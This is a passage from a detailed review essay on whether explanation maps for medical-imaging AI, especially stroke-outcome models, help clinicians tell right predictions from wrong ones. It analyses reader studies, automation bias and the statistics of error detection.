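The CNN's results in Hanoi show why a hospital can't simply adopt a rule that worked elsewhere. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, more concentrated maps were more often right, so the same rule made the detector worse. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is unlikely to be the cause.

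Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings. At the NIH, the CNN's flags for an enlarged heart had a median enrichment of 1.94, against 1.44 for infiltration (hazy patches in the lung). As an invented example, suppose that each finding accounts for half the flags, that every heart map has higher enrichment than every infiltration map, and that enrichment doesn't help tell right from wrong flags for the same finding. At one hospital, 80% of the heart flags and 20% of the infiltration flags are right, so enrichment separates right from wrong flags with an AUC of 0.80. At a second hospital the two percentages are swapped, and the AUC is 0.20. The actual data fit this pattern, because the CNN's median AUC within single findings was only 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

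Stroke units also differ in the patients they treat. Brändli and colleagues noticed that dark maps often accompanied wrong predictions, but more than a quarter of their patients had had a transient ischaemic attack. A dark map could mean something else in a thrombectomy centre, where nearly every patient has a large stroke.

### What a clinician should believe after seeing the map

In Hanoi, the CNN flagged 1,160 findings, and 656 of the flags (56.6%) were wrong. Suppose a clinician could follow up only half of the 1,160 flags. A random half would contain about 328 false alarms. The half with the largest margins would contain about 244 (42.1%), and the half with the most plausible maps, as measured by enrichment, would contain about 292 (50.3%). Neither choice is safe, since even the half with the largest margins leaves out about 168 of the 504 correct flags. Maps were more informative in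 Hanoi than at any other site. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment gave a slightly higher percentage of false alarms than keeping every flag (64.8% against 63.6%).

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a plausible map can justify:

odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(plausible | right) / P(plausible | wrong)

Before a clinician looks at a map, the odds that a Hanoi flag is right are 504 to 656, a probability of 43%. Suppose that 90% of right flags and 90% of wrong flags have a plausible map. Then about 454 right flags and 590 wrong ones have plausible maps, and the probability is still 43%. The ratio in the formula is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so a plausible map gives the clinician no reason to change their mind about the flag.

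With the actual figures, a plausible map raises the probability that a flag is right only slightly, from 43% to 50%. About 57% of the right flags and 45% of the wrong ones were in the half with the most plausible maps, a ratio of 1.3. A large margin has a ratio of 1.8 and raises the probability to 58%. A clinician who became 70% confident in a flag after seeing a plausible map would be treating such maps as three times as common for right flags as for wrong ones.

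Developers can make this problem worse by training a network to produce maps that look right. Explanation regularisation penalises a network during training if its maps colour areas outside the lesion. If the maps then colour the lesion whether the prediction is right or wrong, a plausible map becomes even weaker evidence that the prediction is right. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) cites a public set of brain-tumour images in which the areas outside the tumour are enough to predict the tumour type. A network could therefore rely on those areas while its maps colour the tumour. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because people consult explanations to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it.

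### How strong the evidence is

Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. A map that highlights the heart scores well even if the flag is for a collapsed lung, a mismatch that a radiologist would notice. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists read the maps, so their study can't show how much a radiologist's reading would add. They also tested no summary of the maps other than enrichment. Another measure might work better, such as the disagreement between explanation methods, which was large.

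The NIH labels are another weakness, because software extracted them from radiology reports. Some of the NIH flags counted as wrong were probably real findings that the labels missed, which would make right and wrong flags look more alike. This labeling problem can't explain the Stanford results, where radiologists agreed on the labels and enrichment was still no better than guessing.

Maps helped more with findings that the networks had failed to flag. The CNN's maps were more concentrated for findings it missed than for findings that were truly absent, presumably because it had almost flagged the missed ones. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new hospital, enrichment improved the detection of the CNN's missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi. They think a hospital would do better to use such cases to adjust its thresholds.

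Some studies report that maps differ between right and wrong predictions. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the entropy of the Grad-CAM maps, which measures how widely the colour is spread, distinguished correct from incorrect predictions. This result supports trying other summaries of the maps. But the colour may spread more widely when a prediction is uncertain, so researchers need to test whether entropy helps identify wrong predictions beyond what the model's confidence already shows.

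The other example concerns detecting stroke rather than predicting its outcome. *TrustNet*, a network that detects ischaemic stroke on CT, produced maps that matched visible infarcts in correct detections and coloured unimportant areas in false alarms. The paper bases this on six images covering four kinds of result, so most kinds have only one or two examples. The contrast is also partly true by definition, since a scan without an infarct has only normal tissue to colour. A clinician could check the coloured area for an infarct, but then the clinician's own reading of the scan, rather than the map, would expose the error.

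### From diagnosis to prognosis

A neurologist can't check a forecast against the scan in this way. They can confirm that the coloured tissue is injured, but the scan can't show whether the patient will walk in three months. There is also no agreement on which areas the map should highlight. The same problem arises in *Deep Learning Using Preoperative AS-OCT Predicts Graft Detachment in DMEK*, which uses eye scans to forecast whether a corneal transplant will come loose. Some maps highlighted areas outside the cornea, and the paper can only call these areas debatable.

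A map that highlights a plausible location may even accompany a worse forecast. *Predicting post-operative right ventricular failure using video-based deep learning* describes a network that forecasts heart failure after surgery from ultrasound videos. The paper notes, only as an impression, that the network's predictions seemed to get worse when the maps concentrated on the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart. The septum is a plausible place to focus, because cardiologists have often described its abnormal movement as a warning sign of this kind of failure.

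Many forecasting errors also result from events after the scan. Suppose ten patients have identical scans and clinical data, and a well-calibrated model gives each a 70% risk of an unfavourable outcome. About seven will do badly and three will do well, perhaps because those three avoided pneumonia or had better rehabilitation. The map and the model's confidence are the same for all ten patients, so neither can identify the three. A plausible map is therefore probably weaker evidence of a correct prediction in prognosis than in diagnosis. A map could still expose a gross technical fault, but most wrong forecasts probably have other causes.

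Stroke researchers could test this directly by adapting the design of Chapagai and colleagues. They would train a model at one hospital and choose the plausibility scores before looking at any outcomes. One score could be enrichment for the brain, and another for the infarct. Because neither location is clearly correct, neurologists who didn't know the outcomes should also rate each map. The researchers would then fit

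log-odds(prediction is right) = a + bm + cE

where m is the model's margin, E is the plausibility score, and a, b and c are fitted constants. They would compare this formula with one that leaves out E, first on new patients from the same hospital and then, without refitting, at a second hospital. Maps would be useful as a check only if including E clearly improved the detection of errors at both.

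The analysis should treat favourable and unfavourable predictions separately. Brändli's model was right far more often when it predicted a favourable outcome, so any map feature that differed between the two kinds of prediction would seem to detect errors. Tumour grade confounded the comparison in Jin's study in the same way.

The test would need far more patients than most stroke-outcome studies have had. With the 116 unfavourable predictions in Brändli's study, a worthless plausibility score could easily have an AUC from about 0.39 to 0.61 by chance. Narrowing that range to 0.47–0.53 would take about 1,400 unfavourable predictions, even if half of them were right. A collection as large as the Dutch one, with 2,927 patients, might provide that many.

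## Do explanations improve clinicians' accuracy, confidence or reliance?

Searches of PubMed, a preprint server and the wider web in December 2026 found no study in which clinicians used an explanation map while forecasting a stroke patient's outcome. The searches weren't exhaustive, so they may have missed a small or very recent study.

Liu and Mohd Sharef (2026), in *From Explanation to Clinical Feasibility*, reviewed 74 studies of explainable AI in stroke care, including work on prediction models, interfaces and teams of clinicians and AI. Most of the studies judge explanations by technical measures. Clinicians with AI do better on average than clinicians alone, but the pair rarely does better than whichever of the two is better alone. Adding an explanation doesn't automatically help. Explanations are also stable across a population but unstable for the individual patients clinicians make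 decisions about.

In the closest stroke study, *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (Zihni, Cisek and colleagues, 2026), 12 stroke clinicians tried out a model that predicts the three-month mRS from clinical data rather than images. They saw SHAP scores for individual patients and could change a value, such as blood pressure, to see how the prediction changed. Eight said that exact values for blood pressure, cholesterol and blood glucose added unnecessary detail and made the model harder to understand. Small differences in a reading visibly altered the scores, even though the clinicians, who think in guideline ranges, considered differences that small meaningless. The study used questionnaires and interviews, so it can't show whether the explanations made the clinicians' forecasts more accurate.

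Zihni and colleagues then rebuilt the model to use ranges, such as under 65, 65 to 79, and 80 or over for age. Among patients treated with clot-dissolving drugs, the rebuilt model caught 32% of unfavourable outcomes, down from 39%. The differences were not significant in the two smaller groups, patients who had a thrombectomy and patients who had no treatment to reopen the artery. Giving clinicians the explanation they asked for can therefore make the forecast worse, and nobody has yet tested whether the benefit of a clearer explanation outweighs this loss.

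### Separating the explanation from the prediction

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare three conditions: the clinician alone, the clinician with the prediction, and the clinician with both the prediction and the explanation. If A, B and C are the accuracies in these conditions, then

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

The prediction accounts for B − A, and the explanation for C − B. A study that compares only A with C measures the sum, and it would find a benefit even if the explanation were a blank picture, provided the prediction helped. (A comparison of B with C alone does isolate the explanation, but it can't show whether the system as a whole is worth having.)

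*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared only two conditions. Five readers assessed 250 DWI scans with and without software that outlines suspected infarcts. The two readings were four weeks apart, in random order. With the software, the readers' AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93. They caught 90.6% of the strokes, up from 74.6%, but correctly cleared 84.0% of the stroke-free scans, down from 88.8%.

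The outline is the software's prediction, so two conditions are enough to test it. The result doesn't apply to a map that explains a forecast, even though both colour a brain scan. The readers could compare an outline with the tissue underneath, which isn't possible with a forecast. They seem to have done so, since the software wrongly marked half of the stroke-free scans but the readers reported a stroke on only 16% of them.

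The order of readings also matters. If every clinician works alone first, then with the prediction and finally with the explanation, C − B includes the effect of seeing the case again. Researchers can vary the order or leave several weeks between readings, as Jeong and colleagues did. They could also give some clinicians an extra look at the scan without a map.

### Neurosurgeons grading brain tumours

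The closest experiment in brain imaging is *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to decide from MRI scans whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a less aggressive grade II or III tumour. Tissue samples had already established the correct diagnoses. For each of 25 patients, the surgeons gave their own answer, could revise it after seeing the model's prediction, and could revise it again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The model was right for 22 of the 25 patients.

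The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The 5.2-percentage-point gain from the prediction was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further 0.8-point gain from the map was not (p = 0.35).

The individual decisions show where the improvement came from. The table sorts 759 of them by who was right.

| Who was right | Surgeon alone | With prediction | With prediction and map |
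|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon and model | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| Model only | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Surgeon only | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Neither | 39 | 47 | 46 |

The prediction could have corrected the surgeon in 94 decisions and misled the surgeon in 50. The surgeons followed it in 36 of the 94 and 8 of the 50, so they were already somewhat selective before they saw a map. Perfectly appropriate reliance would have meant following it in all 94 and rejecting it in all 50, which would have made them right in 720 of the 759 decisions (95%). They were right in 654 (86%) with the prediction and 659 (87%) with the map. These percentages are slightly lower than the averages above because six surgeons stopped early and contributed fewer decisions.

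The map hardly helped, although there was plenty of room for improvement. It led surgeons to change their answers only 13 times, nine times correctly and four times incorrectly. Only three of these changes corrected an answer where the surgeon had agreed with a wrong prediction. Jin and colleagues think this is because a map shows where the evidence is but gives no reason or clinical feature that a doctor could use to question the prediction.

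The surgeons also disagreed about the maps. They rated from 0 to 10 how closely each one matched their own judgment, and the ratings of each map had a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points. One map for a wrong prediction averaged 6.7, while one for a correct prediction averaged 3.1.

Before each map, surgeons were asked whether they wanted to see an explanation, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of their cases. They were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model. A summary of the model's test results raised their trust more than the maps did. Average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 after they saw the summary, before they had seen any cases, and was 6.6 after they had worked through the predictions and maps.

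The result for the map is less conclusive than the result for the prediction. Jin and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the large effect of the prediction, not a small extra effect of the map. The surgeons also saw the map moments after committing to an answer, which may have made them reluctant to change it again. A more faithful map might have helped more, too. The group chose SmoothGrad as the most faithful of 16 methods, but it had done badly in the test with planted tumours.

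The experiment resembles stroke-outcome prediction most closely in its images and doctors, but the task was different. Neurosurgeons can recognise features of a glioblastoma on a scan, and those in the experiment were right more than 80% of the time without help. The neurologists in the Bern comparison did much worse, even with clinical data and MRI. A stroke model's predictions would therefore probably differ from its users' more often, so a map could do more good than it did here if it helped them choose between the two forecasts, and more harm if it misled them.

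### Ten sonographers

An average can hide opposite effects on different people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here the participants had to judge by eye, which none of them had been trained to do. The task resembles forecasting an mRS from a scan because both require estimating a number that nobody can read directly off the image. Unlike fetal age, though, a stroke outcome also depends on what happens after the scan.

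The model compares parts of the new head image with parts of training images of heads of known age. Its explanation shows the matching pairs with the relevant areas highlighted, which gives a user more information than a heatmap of a single image. The participants estimated 65 ages at each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone at the first stage, saw the model's estimate at the second, and saw both the estimate and the explanation at the third.

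Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. Once again, most of the improvement came from the prediction (7.8 of the 9.2 days), and the further improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant.

Nicolson and colleagues report that six participants improved after the explanation was added, by 7.1, 7.1, 5.9, 2.8, 1.1 and 0.2 days. Four got worse, by 0.4, 1.2, 4.4 and 4.6 days.

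These ten figures let us compare each participant with themselves, which is a better test than the paper's comparison of the two stages as if different people had taken part in each. The average improvement is 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. An improvement of 4.5 days would remove more than a quarter of the error that remained at the second stage. The study therefore neither showed that the explanation helped nor ruled out a worthwhile benefit.

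Some of the spread between individuals is probably chance, but the participants' comments suggest that part of it is real. One of the two who improved most wrote that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding. This person's estimates fell within the model's predicted range 49% of the time before the explanation and 98% afterwards. For another participant, that share fell from 97% to 69%, and their estimates became less accurate by 4.4 days. This person said the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stop looking at its estimates. Because the model was much more accurate than either participant, the explanations affected their accuracy by changing how closely they followed it. The figures don't show that the explanations helped them spot which estimates were good.

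Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict which participants would benefit from the explanations. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved (the correlation with the change in error was −0.74), but a hospital would get that information too late to decide whom to give explanations to.

### Measuring reliance on an estimate

When the answer is a number, reliance can be partial. Nicolson and colleagues measured it with the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the model as a share of the original gap:

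weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight measures how far users moved from their first estimate towards the model's, from 0 if they ignored the model to 1 if they adopted its estimate. A sonographer who first estimates 200 days, then revises to 186 after seeing the model's estimate of 180, has a weight of 14/20, or 0.7. The average weight was 0.65 with the prediction and 0.71 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

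They also needed a definition of appropriate reliance that didn't require estimates to be simply right or wrong. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or didn't move towards it when it was further away. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the prediction and 69.2% with the explanation, which again was not a significant difference. The measure is crude because moving one day towards the model's estimate counts the same as adopting it.

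Researchers would need to change this definition before using it for stroke forecasts. Suppose a neurologist estimates a patient's risk of an unfavourable outcome at 50%, the model estimates 70%, and the neurologist moves to 70%. If the model is well calibrated, about three in ten such patients will do well. The definition would count the neurologist as over-relying in those three cases, although following the model was reasonable. A stroke study would have to judge reliance over many patients, for example by whether the revised probabilities were better calibrated and separated good from bad outcomes more clearly.

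The participants' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.18 alone to 3.33 with the prediction and 3.39 with the explanation. Both increases were statistically significant, but the second is tiny, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that some participants may have felt surer only because they were doing the task for the third time. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 after the explanations, though this could be due to chance. The participants' comfort with the idea of using such software in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end.

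### Expertise and the amount of explanation

Experienced clinicians may gain less from an explanation. In 2023, Gaube and colleagues published an experiment in which 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without explanatory marks on the image. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues report in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* that the non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with the marks (p = 0.042), while the radiologists showed no clear benefit (p = 0.12). The marks did not affect either group's confidence in the diagnosis.

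These two p-values don't establish that explanations help non-specialists but not specialists. They are on either side of the usual threshold of 0.05, but the effects in the two groups could still be similar. Only a direct test could establish a difference between the groups. A difference is still plausible, because a mark on an X-ray shows a doctor with little radiology training where to look, although a map explaining a stroke forecast can't help in quite the same way. It would also fit the provisional finding that the MR PREDICTS score helped less experienced neurologists more than experts, though that score came without an explanation.

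Clinicians can be less accurate when an AI gives them more explanation. In Rezaeian and Asan's 2025 experiment, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with AI support that included progressively more explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanations as going from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location and then to more detailed maps with confidence attached. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the fuller explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. The clinicians also found the fuller explanations harder to understand, and they didn't trust the AI more. This suggests caution about putting maps, scores and confidence figures on the same screen in a stroke unit, where decisions are urgent.

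Jin and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 study in which Sayres and colleagues tested heatmaps as an aid to grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images. In that study too, the predictions improved doctors' accuracy, and adding heatmaps didn't improve it further. In another experiment that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, sixteen orthopaedic surgeons also diagnosed no more accurately when colour-coded maps accompanied the AI's predictions.

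Evidence from working hospitals is scarce. Ud Din and colleagues describe a trial in which 45 emergency department physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. A system tested at three other centres significantly improved diagnosis. This result supports the system as a whole, but the improvement can be attributed to the explanations only if some clinicians received the same predictions without them.

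### What clinicians say about explanations

Clinicians are much more positive about explanations when researchers ask for their opinion. In the Atlanta survey by Darla and colleagues, 45 of 57 clinicians (79%) said that understanding an AI system's output raises their trust in it. The same number called over-reliance a risk to patients, so at least 33 clinicians agreed with both statements. They seem to have seen no contradiction in wanting explanations that raise trust while worrying about too much trust, and there is none if explanations raise trust only when the AI is right.

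Radiologists gave similarly favourable answers in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026). Ten specialists from eight British institutions used a simulated AI system to help assess how far lung cancers had spread. They rated three kinds of explanation: the image features that influenced the result, higher-level medical concepts, and general information about how the algorithm works. They were more willing to adopt the system with any of the three than with no explanation, and they considered the explanations useful for confirming or challenging the AI's recommendations.

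The specialists believed an explanation would help them challenge the AI, but the study measured their willingness and how useful they thought explanations would be, not whether they challenged the right recommendations. Jin and colleagues measured both surgeons' opinions and their decisions. In the survey, the surgeons most often said they would consult a map to build and calibrate their trust in the AI, to verify its decisions, or when they doubted a prediction. When they used the maps on real scans, nearly all their decisions stayed the same.

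Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists saw six types of explanation output and often rated their understanding higher than it was. Neurologists who call a stroke map clear in a survey may therefore still misread it. For example, they might take a faint map to mean weak evidence of injury, when a map can also be faint because the model is almost certain.

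In *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (2020), therapists compared three ways of assessing patients' exercises on video: without AI, with predicted scores, and with predicted scores and an analysis explaining them. They rated the version with the analysis as significantly more useful than the one without AI, and said they would be more inclined to use it. Their other ratings, including trust and effort, didn't differ significantly between these two versions. As in the accuracy studies, comparing explained scores with no AI can't show whether the therapists valued the analysis or the scores.

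### What the reviews counted

The review by Rosenbacke and colleagues covers ten studies published up to March 2023. In five of them, explanations increased clinicians' trust. In three they had no effect, and in two they could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent the explanations were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one included only two physicians.

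The review included studies that measured trust, whether or not they measured performance, and most relied on questionnaires or interviews. Gaube's experiment is an exception because it also measured accuracy. So is a study of 13 radiologists reading knee images, which found no association between confidence and accuracy. If this holds more widely, an explanation that makes doctors more confident may not make them more accurate.

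Ud Din and colleagues searched up to November 2025 and included 51 imaging studies with 861 clinicians. Most studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians. In 21 studies, researchers either had a few specialists look over the explanations or asked clinicians for their opinions, without measuring what the clinicians did. Another 26 were controlled experiments, studies that combined tasks with interviews, or tests in clinical practice. The other four were technical studies with specialists, such as eye-tracking studies.

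The review also states that 34 studies explicitly measured decision-making or accuracy. That can't be right if 21 of the 51 studies measured no behaviour, which leaves only 30. About half of the studies therefore measured performance in some way, and the exact number depends on how one classifies the borderline cases.

According to the review, explanations had a positive effect on decisions in 23 of those 34 studies. But Ud Din and colleagues accepted either no explanation or no AI as the baseline, so the tally mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of predictions. One of their examples of a positive effect is the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among neurosurgeons, nearly all of which came from the prediction, as they correctly describe elsewhere in the review. The tally doesn't show how many of the 23 studies would still count as positive if each were compared with the prediction alone.

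Only eight studies met the review's standard for a low risk of bias, and the review reports how clinicians' diagnoses were affected in three of them. The maps made no significant difference to the neurosurgeons, the emergency physicians didn't change their decisions, and the clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did worse with more explanation. A few studies of heatmaps found better accuracy, but two of these were before-and-after comparisons with only nine and four clinicians. The review's conclusion, which is fair given the results of the better studies, is that heatmaps can improve clinicians' opinion of an AI system but rarely lead to measurably better diagnoses.

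### Why more trust is not enough

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that trust isn't beneficial in itself, because doctors make mistakes when they trust wrong advice and when they distrust correct advice. In an invented example based on the Bern accuracies, the model's forecast is right for 72 of 100 stroke patients and a neurologist's for 64. Both are right for 52 patients, only the model is right for 20, only the neurologist is right for 12, and both are wrong for 16. The neurologist would be right for 84 patients if they switched to the model's forecast only when it was correct, but for just 52 if they switched only when it was wrong.

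Trust matters only for the 32 patients on whom they disagree. If the neurologist follows the model in half of these cases, chosen without any insight into who is right, the number of correct forecasts is

64 + 10 − 6 = 68

Now suppose a map makes the neurologist trust the model more, so that they follow the model in three quarters of the disagreements. The number of correct predictions rises to 64 + 15 − 9 = 70. Following the model every time would raise it only to 72, the model's score, and the neurologist's judgment would contribute nothing. A map that helped the neurologist tell which of the two was right could raise it as high as 84.

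The model might be less accurate at another hospital, with the neurologist right for 72 patients and the model for 64. The neurologist alone is right for 20 patients, and the model alone for 12. If the neurologist again went from following the model in half of their disagreements to following it in three quarters, the number of correct forecasts would fall from 68 to 66. A questionnaire would still show the same improvement in trust at both hospitals.

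## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Extra trust in a model costs correct forecasts whenever the neurologist is right and the model is wrong, unless the explanation also helps the neurologist recognise the model's mistakes. Average accuracy is a poor test of whether it does, because a good model makes few mistakes. If q is the share of cases that the model gets right, then

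average change = q × (change when the model is right) + (1 − q) × (change when it is wrong)

Suppose an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 2 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 8 when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, the average change is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. A study that measured only average accuracy would find no effect, even though the explanation made clinicians worse at catching the model's errors.

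A model's natural errors also tend to occur in difficult cases, where clinicians struggle anyway. Some researchers therefore plant errors by deciding in advance which cases come with wrong advice. Others use a model's own mistakes but control how many each participant sees.

Wrong advice can lead clinicians into two kinds of error, customarily called omission and commission errors (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*). A clinician makes an omission error by missing something that the software failed to flag, and a commission error by giving up a correct judgement because the software disagrees.

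### How far radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the advice itself. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

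| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the left column, so the gap between the columns is larger than the harm done by wrong advice. But with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists rated only between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones only between five and six. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not notice how vulnerable its junior staff were to wrong suggestions.

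Wrong advice can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median share of cancers the radiologists caught fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. Missed cancers like these are omission errors, and a map may be little help with them because the model has detected nothing to highlight.

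Skill doesn't always protect clinicians from being misled by software. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of older software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Readers who were worst at telling cancers from normal images detected 1.6 percentage points more of the cancers when they used the software, but the six best readers detected 14.5 points fewer.

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed several safeguards, including teaching users how the system reasons. Explanations are supposed to do something similar for each case. If they work, wrong advice should do less damage when it comes with an explanation.

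### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether explanation maps help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

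All the clinicians first judged two patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 231 of them to see predictions alone and 226 to see predictions with heatmaps. Both groups saw three patients with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from deliberately biased models. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows accuracy in the other conditions, with the change from 73.0% and its 95% interval in brackets.

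| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9; 0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4% (+4.4; 2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3; −15.5 to −7.2) | 63.9% (−9.1; −13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions did much more harm than the standard ones did good. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with an interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm. That is a little stronger than the data allow, because the interval excludes a full recovery but includes a recovery of almost two thirds of the loss. Heatmaps also seemed to help about as much with the standard model (1.5 points) as with the biased ones, whereas a tool for catching errors should help mainly when the model is wrong.

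The maps had a good chance of helping clinicians, because they could show the kinds of faults these models had. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a network that had learned to estimate age from X-rays. The researchers presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or over got high scores. The heatmap for one patient without pneumonia highlighted the collarbones, breastbone and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another biased model that predicted heart failure in overweight people, with an explanation that highlighted body fat.

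These maps prevented little of the damage, even though they seem to have been faithful and most doctors know that pneumonia is in the lungs, not the collarbone. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor might see colour on the bones without concluding that the model's prediction isn't based on evidence of pneumonia.

### Boxes that speed up acceptance

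A chest X-ray experiment published in 2024 tested two kinds of explanation for AI advice with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. One kind used boxes to mark the regions that supposedly led to the advice, like a very precise explanation map. The other showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own. Radiologists, rather than a real model, produced the advice and both kinds of explanation.

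Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice. The researchers randomly chose which two had wrong advice for each physician, so the difficulty of the images can't explain the results.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was correct. With wrong advice, about three quarters of diagnoses were wrong whichever explanation the physicians saw, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

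The physicians also spent less time on advice that came with boxes (about 19 seconds) than on advice that came with an example (23 seconds), even when the advice was wrong. To measure reliance without checking, the researchers calculated how quickly each physician moved towards or away from the advice. This speed was higher with boxes for both correct and wrong advice. The physicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not clearly differ between the two explanations, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change in their behaviour.

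Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes were better or worse than advice alone. How often physicians made the right diagnosis despite wrong advice varied greatly with the finding. When the advice wrongly suggested congested lung vessels, 24 of 45 physicians still recognised a pneumonia in the upper lung, but only 8 of 58 identified a rib fracture when the advice suggested a lung nodule. Many physicians missed the fracture even with correct advice, so it was hard to spot anyway.

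### A map beside the text

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *Fool Me Once?*, which tested them against written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: AI advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a written explanation, and with both. The advice was correct 70% of the time. All of it came from the same network, though participants believed they were using four different systems.

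Across all X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Text therefore increased over-reliance on the advice, and adding a map reduced it.

Three radiologists had rated how correct the clinical content of each explanation was, separately from the advice. An explanation can be more or less correct than the advice it supports. In one case, the network wrongly suggested atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and explanations that the radiologists had rated highly misled participants.

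The combination of map and text worked best when a good explanation accompanied correct advice or a poor explanation accompanied wrong advice. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the advice, maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

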